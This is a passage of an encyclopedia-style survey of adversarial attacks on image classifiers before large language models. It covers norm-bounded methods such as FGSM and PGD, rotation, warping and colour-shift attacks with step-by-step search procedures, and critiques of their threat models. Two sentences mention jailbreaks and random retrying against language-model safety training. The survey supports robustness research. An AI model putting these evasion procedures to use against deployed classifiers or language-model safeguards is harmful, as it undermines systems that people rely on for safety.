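# Unrestricted and semantic adversarial examples in image classification before large language models

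## What adversarial examples are, and why researchers bounded them by a norm (2013 to 2017)

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, the attacker alters a photograph that a classifier had labelled correctly so that the classifier mislabels it, although people still see the same thing in it. Research on such images grew quickly after 2013. Most of it studied changes too small to notice and measured their size with a norm, a mathematical notion of length. A smaller body of work, most active between 2017 and 2021, grew out of dissatisfaction with these rules. It let the attacker rotate, recolour, edit or invent images, provided people could still tell what they showed. The resulting images are called "unrestricted" or "semantic" adversarial examples.

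### Image classifiers and the finding of 2013

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. The colour images in CIFAR-10, a widely used test set, are 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. An image classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one label from a fixed set. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, including frog, truck and airplane.

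Most classifiers of this period are neural networks, which are long chains of simple operations with many adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. The network computes a probability for each label and outputs the most probable one. The loss function L(θ, x, y) is large when the network gives a low probability to the correct label y for image x. The gradient of the loss shows which way to change each parameter to increase the loss, and training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows which way to change each pixel value slightly to increase the loss.

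Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a classifier assign a chosen wrong label to x + r, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine that balanced the size of the change against the network's loss on the wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. AlexNet, a leading network for classifying photographs at the time, labelled a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after they were changed this way. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file.

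Whether a change fools a network depends much more on its direction than on its size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while crafted changes about one sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.

The errors also carried over between models. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST data and built adversarial digits against the first. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of them, but when they enlarged the same changes by about 40% on average, it misclassified 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of equal size. This matters for security because it allows a black-box attack, in which the attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Such an attacker can build a substitute model and craft examples against it that may also fool the target. In a white-box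 attack, the attacker has full access to the model.

The name "adversarial examples" dates from this paper. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a written version of a lecture, Goodfellow (2018) recalls coining the name while helping to write the paper. He also notes that Battista Biggio's group had published similar gradient-based attacks earlier in 2013. By 2018 Goodfellow preferred the broad definition given at the start of this section, which does not mention small changes. The narrow usage has survived in papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which defines an adversarial example as the result of a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real input.

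### Measuring a change

Researchers need a way to measure how small a change to an image is. Let δ be the list of differences between the altered image and the original image x. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) list three norms in common use in their survey *Adversarial Examples*. The ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many entries changed, or for colour images how many pixels. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, is the size of the largest single difference. All the images within a distance ε of x form the norm ball around x.

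The three can give very different sizes for the same change. Moving every one of the 3,072 numbers in the 32×32 colour image by 8/255, a common budget for CIFAR-10, gives an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 (about 0.031) and an ℓ2 size of √3072 × 8/255 (about 1.74). The ℓ0 size is the maximum, since every pixel has changed. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives almost the same ℓ2 size, √3 (about 1.73), but the ℓ∞ size is 1, the maximum, and the ℓ0 size is one pixel.

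Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that causes an error. Later work mostly turned the problem round, fixing a budget ε and looking for the most damaging change within it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here p denotes the norm used, and a change within the limit is called a norm-bounded perturbation. A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. The formula specifies the attacker's goal, which is a high loss on a given image, and what the attacker is allowed to do, which is make any change to that image that stays inside the ball.

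### Attacks and training inside the norm ball

The first cheap way of attacking this problem takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by exactly ε in that direction:

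δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

If the loss were linear in the image, no other change within the ℓ∞ budget could raise it more. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of their neural networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain why so crude a step works. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n inputs shifts by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the total rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. In the CIFAR-10 example, each number contributes only about 0.03m, but 3,072 of them together contribute about 96m. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to suffer from the same effect. This became one of the most popular explanations of adversarial examples, but later measurements count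 against it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper that split networks into the regions on which they are exactly linear, found more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The reason FGSM works is therefore less settled than the 2014 argument suggested.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point in the ball and repeats the gradient-sign step many times. At each step, the attacker computes a fresh gradient, moves a small distance in the direction of its sign, and projects the result back into the ball. For ℓ∞, projection means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for using PGD, an existing procedure, as the standard test. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images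 and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies on the gradient of the loss, would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that there might be isolated points with higher loss that gradient steps seldom reach.

Adversarial training uses such attacks as training material. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried it with FGSM, giving equal weight to the loss on clean digits and on attacked ones, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. (Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more.) But Mądry and colleagues showed that with large budgets a network trained this way can overfit to the one-step attack and have no resistance at all to PGD. They restated the aim as a problem in two layers:

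minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attack solves the inner problem, and ordinary training solves the outer one. In practice, researchers run PGD on each batch of training images and update the parameters using the attacked images instead of the originals. A classical theorem guarantees that this update lowers the worst-case loss when the functions are smooth. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

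On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the trained network reached 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. Results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. At ε = 8/255, the network scored 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same design with normal training. It scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps. Such figures are upper limits on accuracy under attack, since a better attack can only lower them. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label.

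### What the norm ball bought

All these percentages depend on knowing the correct labels for images that an attacker has created and no person has labelled. Under a norm bound, x + δ keeps the label of x if it is close enough to x, so a computer can score millions of attacks without asking anyone. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen this in 2014, when they compared adversarial training to requesting labels for new points, with a rule that "copies labels from nearby points" in place of the human labeller.

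The rule fails when ε is too large. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which fools every classifier and every person. Below that limit, the choice of norm affects how large ε can be before the ball includes images of other classes. In Goodfellow's lecture, one MNIST 4 and one 9 are 2.83 apart in ℓ2 distance, while a 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel is 4.8 from its clean original. An ℓ2 ball wide enough to include the noisy 4 would therefore also include digits of other classes. In ℓ∞ distance, the noisy 4 is 0.3 from its original, while the closest pair of digits from different classes is 0.76 apart (he left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s).

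Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the perturbations ought to be imperceptible. He argues that researchers would ideally test a classifier on every possible image, and that ε should be as large as possible without changing an image's correct label. He describes the norm ball as a "toy game" and as the fruit fly of the field, useful for basic research because the problem is clear and hard. He had hoped that a simple idea would solve the toy problem and also work on inputs that are difficult to score. By mid-2018 he found the results disappointing, because the best defences came from training directly on the test criterion and did not carry over to attacks outside the ball.

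That account was written in hindsight, and the papers of the time read somewhat differently. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues justified the max norm partly by the precision of sensors. They argued that an image file with 256 levels per value discards anything finer, so a classifier should not react to smaller differences. Mądry and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "secure neural networks are within reach", which suggests they did not see this as a toy problem, though they also named richer notions of similarity between images as important future work. Many other papers explicitly presented small perturbations as a security threat. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues criticized that claim in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) for lacking a realistic attacker.

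Earlier security research mostly did not impose such a limit. Serban and colleagues trace the study of attacks on learned classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters by changing the body of the e-mail. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, counts these as the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters. A spammer in this literature could usually alter every character as long as the e-mail kept its advertisement, though Gilmer and colleagues mention one spam paper that imposed an ℓ0 limit, with a realistic justification. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) describes a similar condition for malware, which must still run and do its harm after it is altered. One can often check this by running the program. No comparable test exists for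 whether a picture still shows a cat, short of showing it to people, which helps explain why image research relied so heavily on distance.

### Two meanings of "unrestricted"

Once researchers dropped the norm limit, they used the word "unrestricted" for two different things.

In the strict sense of "unrestricted", the attacker may submit any input, as long as people agree on what it shows. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) define this formally in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. Let o(x) be the label people give to an image x that looks legitimate to them, and let f(x) be the classifier's label. An unrestricted adversarial example is any such x where o(x) ≠ f(x). The definition doesn't involve an original image or a distance, and it includes norm-bounded examples as a subset. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) use "unrestricted" in the same way in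 *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, and accept that human judges must therefore look at every attack image.

In the looser sense, the attacker still starts from an existing photograph but may change it by any amount. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) alters texture and colour. *ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) recolours parts of a scene and keeps the new colours within ranges that people accept as natural. These attacks therefore have limits, but a norm does not express them. Many of the resulting images are semantic adversarial examples, which still show a person the same thing but receive a different label from the classifier, even though their pixel values may be far from the original's.

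The looser sense stays close to the original mathematics. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, writes the attack as a function f(x, η) that transforms the image x, with the settings η restricted to a set that preserves the image's meaning. The norm-bounded attack is the case where f adds a small η to x. But f need not be addition. If η is an angle of rotation or a shift in hue, the attacker maximises the same loss over a few numbers instead of 3,072 pixel values.

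## Attacks by rotation, shifting and recolouring (2017 and 2018)

If a 32×32 picture of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, it looks the same. But every black pixel has become white and every white pixel black, so each of the picture's 3,072 values has changed by 1, the maximum possible. The ℓ2 size of the change is √3072, or about 55, roughly 32 times the common CIFAR-10 limit of 1.74. A max-norm ball needs ε = 1 to contain the shifted picture, and a ball of that size contains every possible image.

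Photographs are less extreme, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. But Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that for most images a one-pixel shift is a large change in any ℓp norm, although people barely notice it. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) scaled, rotated and shifted every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set, and none of the results stayed within the usual norm limits. A classifier could therefore withstand every norm-bounded attack and still misclassify a slightly tilted picture.

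### The smallest movement that changes a label

Fawzi and Frossard (2015) made an early measurement of this weakness in *Manitest*. They looked for the smallest combination of shift, rotation and change of scale that makes a classifier err, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest change of any kind.

To do this, they had to decide which of two movements is smaller, and the ℓ2 distance between images measures this poorly. Once a white object on a black background no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further doesn't increase the distance, so a slight shift can give the same distance as a long shift with a large rotation. They therefore measured the length of the path through the intermediate images. Their algorithm starts from the original image and visits movements in order of increasing path length until it reaches one that changes the label.

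On MNIST, a convolutional network (the standard design for images) and a scattering transform had almost the same error rates, 0.7% and 0.8%. The scattering transform tolerated larger shifts, scoring 2.1 compared with 1.7, so accuracy on ordinary images did not determine how large a shift a classifier could tolerate. Among the networks with one, two and three layers tested on CIFAR-10, tolerance improved with depth. Even for the three-layer network, though, the change that altered the label was hardly perceptible on images with an average score or lower. Because tolerance improved with depth and this network still got 22.7% of ordinary test images wrong, it was reasonable in 2015 to hope that better networks would overcome the problem.

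### Rotation and shifting as an attack

Two years later, much better networks still had this weakness. In December 2017, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2017) treated the same movements as an attack in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*. The group, which included Mądry, used network designs from the PGD paper.

Their attacker controls three numbers: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

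u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The new positions rarely land on the pixel grid, so the program blends neighbouring pixels to fill each square and paints the empty corners black. To keep the picture recognisable, Engstrom and colleagues limited the angle to 30 degrees either way and the shift to about 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, they allowed 24 pixels on images 299 pixels wide.

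Within these limits the attacker maximises the same loss as before, and the paper compares three ways of searching. The first follows the gradient, as PGD does, but adjusts the two shifts and the angle instead of the pixels. It starts from a random setting and takes 200 steps. The second tries ten random settings and keeps the one on which the model does worst. The third checks a full grid of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 settings in all. An attacker could not search pixels this way, because a CIFAR-10 image would have 2³⁰⁷² variants even if each of its 3,072 colour values had only two options.

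The table gives the accuracy of normally trained networks, in per cent, from the expanded 2019 version of the paper.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random setting | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Full grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

The grid search reduces the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to less than 3%, and settings between the grid points may reduce it further. Trying ten random settings per image causes most of that drop, and is a black-box attack that needs only ten queries. This works because settings that fool the network are fairly common. Most images fail at only a few grid points, but a sizeable minority fail at a fifth of them or more. Attackers later used similar random retrying against the safety training of language models.

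Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the black corners and the lost edges of the picture caused the drop in accuracy. They trained and tested networks on images with a wide black margin, so that no rotation or shift could push any of the original picture out of view. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and to 15.4% on ImageNet, the latter lower than without the margin.

### Why following the gradient fails

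The gradient search did surprisingly badly. On CIFAR-10, 200 steps lowered accuracy slightly less than a single random rotation and shift. Mądry and colleagues had found the opposite inside the norm ball, where PGD reached almost the same loss from every starting point.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss as a function of angle and shift for a few images. The surface had many peaks, most of them low. A search that only climbs stops at the nearest peak, where the network usually still gives the right answer. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction to follow. The angles that fool a network also don't form one continuous range. The network may misclassify a photograph at one angle, classify it correctly at a slightly larger one, and misclassify it again at a still larger one.

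They suggested that the obstacle is the small number of parameters. A search that can adjust thousands of pixel values can usually find another direction to improve in when one fails, but a search over three numbers soon runs out of directions. This is a conjecture, though it fits another attack from the same winter, described below, in which gradient search succeeded by moving every pixel separately.

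The failure hardly matters for testing a network, because running 775 evaluations per image is feasible. Adversarial training is harder because it attacks every training image repeatedly, and for rotations the fast method was weak while the strong one was too slow.

### Norm-bounded training does not carry over

Adversarial training in the ℓ∞ ball gave networks little or no protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, the grid attack reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for the standard network. Nearly all of the difference came from shifts. With rotation alone, the two networks had about the same accuracy (72% and 71%), but with shifts alone the ℓ∞-trained network had 34% and the standard one 90%. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞-trained network did slightly better than the standard one (6.0% compared with 2.8%).

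The gap between the MNIST networks varies across experiments, so it does not prove that norm-bounded training does harm. In the first version of the paper, which used a finer grid and a network with one layer removed, both MNIST networks scored under 0.4%. Rowe and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 using TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network for giving different outputs on a clean image and its attacked copy. Their ℓ∞-trained MNIST networks scored about 0.6% and their standard network 0.2%. On CIFAR-10 the standard network scored higher, at 25.9% compared with 15.5% to 18.5% for the ℓ∞-trained networks. They used a coarser grid of 300 settings and a larger network, which may explain why these scores are higher than Engstrom's. In all these experiments, resistance to attacks inside the norm ball brought no useful resistance to rotation.

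Rowe and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on rotations and shifts. It kept 82% accuracy against them but had 0% against ℓ∞ attacks. They then combined the two attacks by rotating each image and adding a small ℓ∞ perturbation. People cannot see the perturbation, but the ℓ∞-trained networks scored no more than 4% on the combined images. The best defence, which trained on a random mix of rotated, perturbed and combined images, reached 35% against the combined attack. They also proved that in a simple artificial problem, where a linear classifier can be more than 99% accurate on ordinary data, no linear classifier does better than chance against such an attack.

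### What training on rotations recovers

Training on rotated and shifted images helps a lot, at least when the images are small. The simplest method applies a random rotation and shift to each training image. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy against the grid from 2.8% to 58.9%. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy against the grid only from 31.4% to 32.9%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by ten percentage points.

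Engstrom and colleagues did better by training on the ten-try attack, drawing ten random movements of each training image and using the one with the highest loss. They also added voting, in which the network classifies several randomly moved copies of the input and returns the most common answer. The new random movements partly undo the attacker's chosen angle. Together, the two measures brought accuracy against the grid to 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and 56.5% on ImageNet, with little or no loss on ordinary images. With voting alone, a standard CIFAR-10 network scored only 7.9% against the grid, and its accuracy on ordinary images dropped from 92.6% to 80.4%.

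This resistance did not fully carry over even to a variant of the same attack. In the first version of the paper, a CIFAR-10 network trained on rotated images with black corners had 59.9% accuracy against the grid. Its accuracy fell to 40.6% when the attacker filled the corners with a mirror image of the picture instead.

### Small shifts in later networks

Movements much smaller than a 30-degree tilt, which most users would arguably never submit, also cause errors. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that networks could give very different outputs when a pattern moved by a single pixel. Applying the same imperceptible change to every image fooled modern networks 30% of the time.

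Larger training sets have not removed the effect. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, studied widely used models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A one-pixel shift significantly changed that list for about 40% of test images. Some researchers had redesigned networks to be unaffected by shifts, but they assumed that whatever leaves the picture on one side reappears on the other. This doesn't happen when a real camera moves, and realistic one-pixel shifts still fooled these networks 11% of the time. Shifman and Weiss brought the rate for leading models below 5% with a method that lowered accuracy by about one point. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports a redesigned network that kept more of its accuracy than several comparable ones under worst-case shifts of up to six pixels.

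Models that answer questions about pictures have the same trouble. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), rotation changed such models' answers more often than any other everyday alteration tested. For several alterations, a model with eight billion parameters changed its answer at least as often as one with two billion. *RotBench* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that these models remain highly sensitive to changes in colour and geometry.

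### Bending the image

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) lets the attacker move each pixel by its own small amount, whereas a rotation moves the whole picture rigidly. Each pixel of the new image takes its colour from a nearby point in the original, and a pair of numbers (Δu, Δv) gives the horizontal and vertical offset to that point. The attacker therefore chooses 2,048 numbers for a 32×32 image, compared with three for a rotation and shift.

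If neighbouring pixels moved independently, the picture would break up. So Xiao and colleagues minimised a sum of two terms:

L_adv + τ · L_flow

The first term falls as the network's output moves towards a wrong label that the attacker has chosen. The second sums the differences in displacement between all pairs of neighbouring pixels, and the weight τ sets how much smoothness counts. L_flow is zero for a uniform shift of the whole image, however far it goes, but large for a local wrinkle. A norm on pixel values would rank the two in almost the opposite way.

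The blended pixel values change smoothly with the displacements, so the attacker can search for displacements by following gradients, which worked in this case. The attack produced the chosen wrong label for about 99% of CIFAR-10 images on two standard networks. Most of the movement was at the edges of objects. Against adversarially trained networks, the attack succeeded 28% to 50% of the time across MNIST and CIFAR-10, while FGSM succeeded less than 10% of the time on MNIST and at most 23% on CIFAR-10.

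That comparison somewhat favours the new attack, because FGSM had to stay inside the same ℓ∞ budget that the networks had trained on, while the displacement attack had only a penalty for roughness and no fixed budget. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) later reported a different ranking. On a network trained with PGD, displacement succeeded 27% of the time and Carlini and Wagner's attack on pixel values 68%.

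Whether people notice the bending depends on what they are asked. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online workers an original and its altered copy side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers picked the altered one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Aydin and colleagues gave viewers as long as they liked and asked whether the second picture was the same as the first or slightly distorted. Viewers called true copies the same 87% of the time and bent images the same 50.5% of the time. The second test used only ten photographs, but it suggests that bent images look real but can be distinguished from the originals.

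### Shifting the colours

In March 2018, Hosseini and Poovendran introduced semantic adversarial examples as a class in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*. They changed the colours of images but not the geometry, and looked for a family of changes that keeps the object recognisable and is easy to search.

They describe each pixel by hue, saturation and value instead of red, green and blue. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, which runs from 0 to 1 through red, yellow, green and blue and back to red. Saturation measures how strong the colour is, with 0 meaning grey. Value is the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue numbers and roughly measures brightness. The attack adds one number, δH, to the hue of every pixel and another, δS, to every saturation, and leaves value unchanged. For example, adding 1/3 to the hue of a pure red pixel turns it pure green, which changes two of its three colour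 numbers by the maximum amount but keeps its value the same. Using the same shifts for every pixel avoids the visible noise that separate random shifts would produce.

The search is random and makes up to N = 1,000 tries. On try i, counting from 0, it

1. draws δH at random between 0 and 1,
2. draws δS at random between −i/N and i/N,
3. applies both shifts, wrapping hue round the colour wheel and cutting saturation off at 0 and 1,
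4. stops if the network's label has changed.

The first try changes only the hue, and later tries allow gradually larger changes in saturation. This favours small saturation shifts, which look more natural than large ones that leave the image nearly grey or garishly bright. Like the ten-try rotation attack, this attack needs only the network's predictions.

Hosseini and Poovendran's attack reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first try was enough for more than 14% of images. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network did little better, with accuracy falling from 87.3% to 8.4%. The attack was less successful when it had to produce a particular wrong label, which it did 35.4% of the time.

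Hosseini and Poovendran then trained VGG16 on original and colour-shifted images together. Its accuracy under attack rose to 69.1%, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell to 89.9%. They still expected the network to be vulnerable to other semantic attacks, because training on one kind of altered image does not necessarily teach it what defines an object.

A stricter defence against this attack would be a classifier that used only the value of each pixel. Because the attack never changes value, the classifier would give the same answer for every colour-shifted copy of an image. It would be less accurate, however, because colour helps to identify objects. Aydin and colleagues found that converting CIFAR-10 images to greyscale, using a formula slightly different from the one for value, reduced a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 86.3%. The classifier would also have no added protection against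 rotation.

### Does a recoloured object still count?

Hosseini and Poovendran argue that a classifier should recognise an object whose colours have changed, even if the image no longer looks like an ordinary photograph, as with a green horse under a pink sky. They base this on shape bias, a finding from psychology that people name an unfamiliar object mainly by its shape and give less weight to features such as size and texture. They cite a 1988 study of early word learning by Landau, Smith and Jones.

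This is a good reason to think that the label survives, which is all that Hosseini and Poovendran's definition requires. It works well for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles that come in many colours or have distinctive shapes, but it would work less well for labels that separate lemons from limes. It does not show that the images look natural, which they also claim. They support that claim with sample pictures but no test with human viewers, which some later papers on colour attacks included. The late tries in their search can also turn a picture almost grey or push its colours to the limit, so the 5.7% figure may depend partly on images that they themselves would call less natural.

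They also thought Engstrom and colleagues' rotated images might look unnatural because of the black borders and tilted objects. But the attack works without black borders. With mirrored edges, the grid attack in the first version of the rotation paper left a standard CIFAR-10 network with 5.4% accuracy, compared with 8.1% with black edges.

Later colour attacks mostly restricted their colour changes to look more natural. In *Natural Color Fool*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that these restrictions made the attacks weaker against networks they weren't built to fool. They recoloured ImageNet-style photographs to fool one network, ResNet-18, then tested them on another, VGG-19, which misclassified 11.4% of the unaltered photographs. Hosseini and Poovendran's hue-and-saturation attack, which they credit as the first of this type, fooled VGG-19 46.9% of the time, and ColorFool, with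 its protected colour ranges, 27.8% of the time. Their own method fooled it 72.1% of the time, using only combinations of colours taken from real photographs of the same kinds of object and scenery.

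## The 2018 critique of small-perturbation security research

Networks trained against small perturbations had little or no protection against rotated and recoloured pictures. Whether this matters for security depends on what real attackers would do. In July 2018, Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow, David Andersen and George Dahl of Google Brain and Ryan Adams of Princeton examined that question at length in a paper. Goodfellow had helped to start the research they criticised, and he recorded his disagreements in the paper.

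In "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research", Gilmer et al. criticised papers that propose a defence against small perturbations and justify it as a security measure. They did not object to studying such perturbations to understand neural networks, or to much of the older work on spam and malware. In well over fifty recent papers they found the same "standard rules": the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data and may add any perturbation whose norm stays within a set limit. They knew of no applied work that used these rules to secure a real system.

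"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" starts from the premise that a claim about security needs a plausible attacker. Anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers for security reasons should be able to name at least one real system whose attackers would have to follow them. The paper therefore sorts attackers by how much freedom they have and looks for a real example of each kind.

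### Five kinds of attacker

| Class | What the attacker may submit |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so little that a person cannot tell it from the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input that seems genuine to a person |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries a required content |
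| Unconstrained input | Any input at all |

In the first two classes, the attacker must start from an input someone else chose, but the other three require no original input.

One example of a content-preserving attack is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid. An automated system compares streams with the original broadcast and shuts down the copies. The pirate has to show this particular match, but the viewers want the stream to stay up and will tolerate obvious cropping or a wide border. Pirates were already altering streams to evade detection, sometimes by filming a television screen. Someone who posts compromising pictures of a particular person to harass them faces the same constraint, because the victim has to stay recognisable.

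Gilmer and colleagues gave two hypothetical examples of attacks whose inputs must not seem suspicious. In the first, a voicemail or television advertisement contains a hidden command that makes a voice assistant unlock a door or buy something. They admitted that this example requires extra assumptions. Someone must be in the room listening, because otherwise the recording could sound as odd as the attacker liked. The device also must not confirm the command aloud, since that would alert the listener anyway. The second example is more convincing. A group of people banned from a building wants to get any one of its members inside. Cameras compare faces with a list, while guards who don't know the faces watch for odd behaviour. The group can use any disguise that looks like an ordinary, mostly uncovered face.

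Spam and malware are the standard examples of content-constrained inputs, since spam only has to keep its advertisement and malware its harmful function. Some spammers put their text into pictures that they draw from scratch. An internet troll who wants to get an objectionable picture, no matter which one, onto a social network works under the same kind of constraint. Later, so did people who write jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce what its safety training was meant to prevent.

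An unconstrained attacker might be a thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition. Nobody else is watching, so the thief can hold anything in front of the camera.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* found no compelling example of an attack that required an indistinguishable perturbation. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, which can give them deniability or delay detection. But in every case the paper considered, an attacker who failed with an invisible change could make a more visible one or start from a different input. A defence that stops only invisible changes would leave those options open.

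Even if some attacker did need invisibility, the norm would be a poor measure of it. The one-pixel shift described earlier is hard to see but large in any norm. Two images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can also look very different, one nearly identical to it and the other plainly altered. Raising ε doesn't help, because it allows visible changes while still excluding some invisible ones.

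### The stop sign and other stock examples

Some defence papers described a threat, most often an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it and crash. Gilmer and colleagues asked what a person with that goal would do. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and defeats every classifier. A subtle perturbation takes expertise and may fail on the car's actual system. Even the best-known physical attack on stop signs, by Evtimov and colleagues, used changes that were easy to see.

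Road signs blow over in the wind, go missing, and appear on T-shirts. A self-driving car has to cope with all of this however good its sign classifier is, so its designers need other safeguards. Making the classifier resist invisible changes isn't obviously an improvement if it then misreads more ordinary signs.

The comparison depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wanted a sign to keep causing errors for weeks would have a reason to keep it looking normal, since people put fallen signs back up. But a street sign can have scratches and stickers and still look normal, and these are much larger changes than the standard rules permit.

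Other common examples are no more convincing. A driver could perturb a number plate to avoid speeding tickets, but a human may review the photograph if the machine misreads the plate. Mud, or a spray that overexposes the photograph, stops the reviewer from reading the plate too. A forger could alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum, but the bank will reverse the payment sooner if the sum visible on the cheque doesn't match the sum paid. Patterned glasses can make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone with access to a building, but if a guard also checks faces, a good prosthetic mask fools both the system and the guard. At least two defence papers assume that malware authors can change only a few of the features that a detector extracts, but real malware authors rewrite and encrypt their code as they like.

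Some leading researchers on norm-bounded attacks accepted part of this criticism. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye, Goodfellow, Mądry and colleagues noted that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

### The test set attack

Besides attackers who would ignore the norm limit, Gilmer and colleagues described one who does not alter images at all. In the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images, such as those set aside for testing, until the classifier gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable because each misclassified some ordinary images.

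If a classifier mislabels a fraction r of ordinary images, an attacker who submits such images at random needs 1/r tries on average to find an error. On CIFAR-10, that is about 8 tries against Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network (r = 12.7%) and about 21 against the same architecture trained normally (r = 4.8%). Gilmer and colleagues cited eleven papers whose defences raised the error rate on ordinary images. They concluded that one should assume such a defence makes a system less secure unless its designers can say which attackers they expect and why the lost accuracy is worth it.

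The usual measure of robustness hides this weakness because it averages over randomly drawn starting images. It takes the worst perturbation of each image, but never the worst image. Goodfellow worked out the consequences in his 2019 research agenda. Suppose an attacker can submit m inputs and simply repeats the first mistake found. The error rate over the whole attack is then about

(m − 1/r) / m

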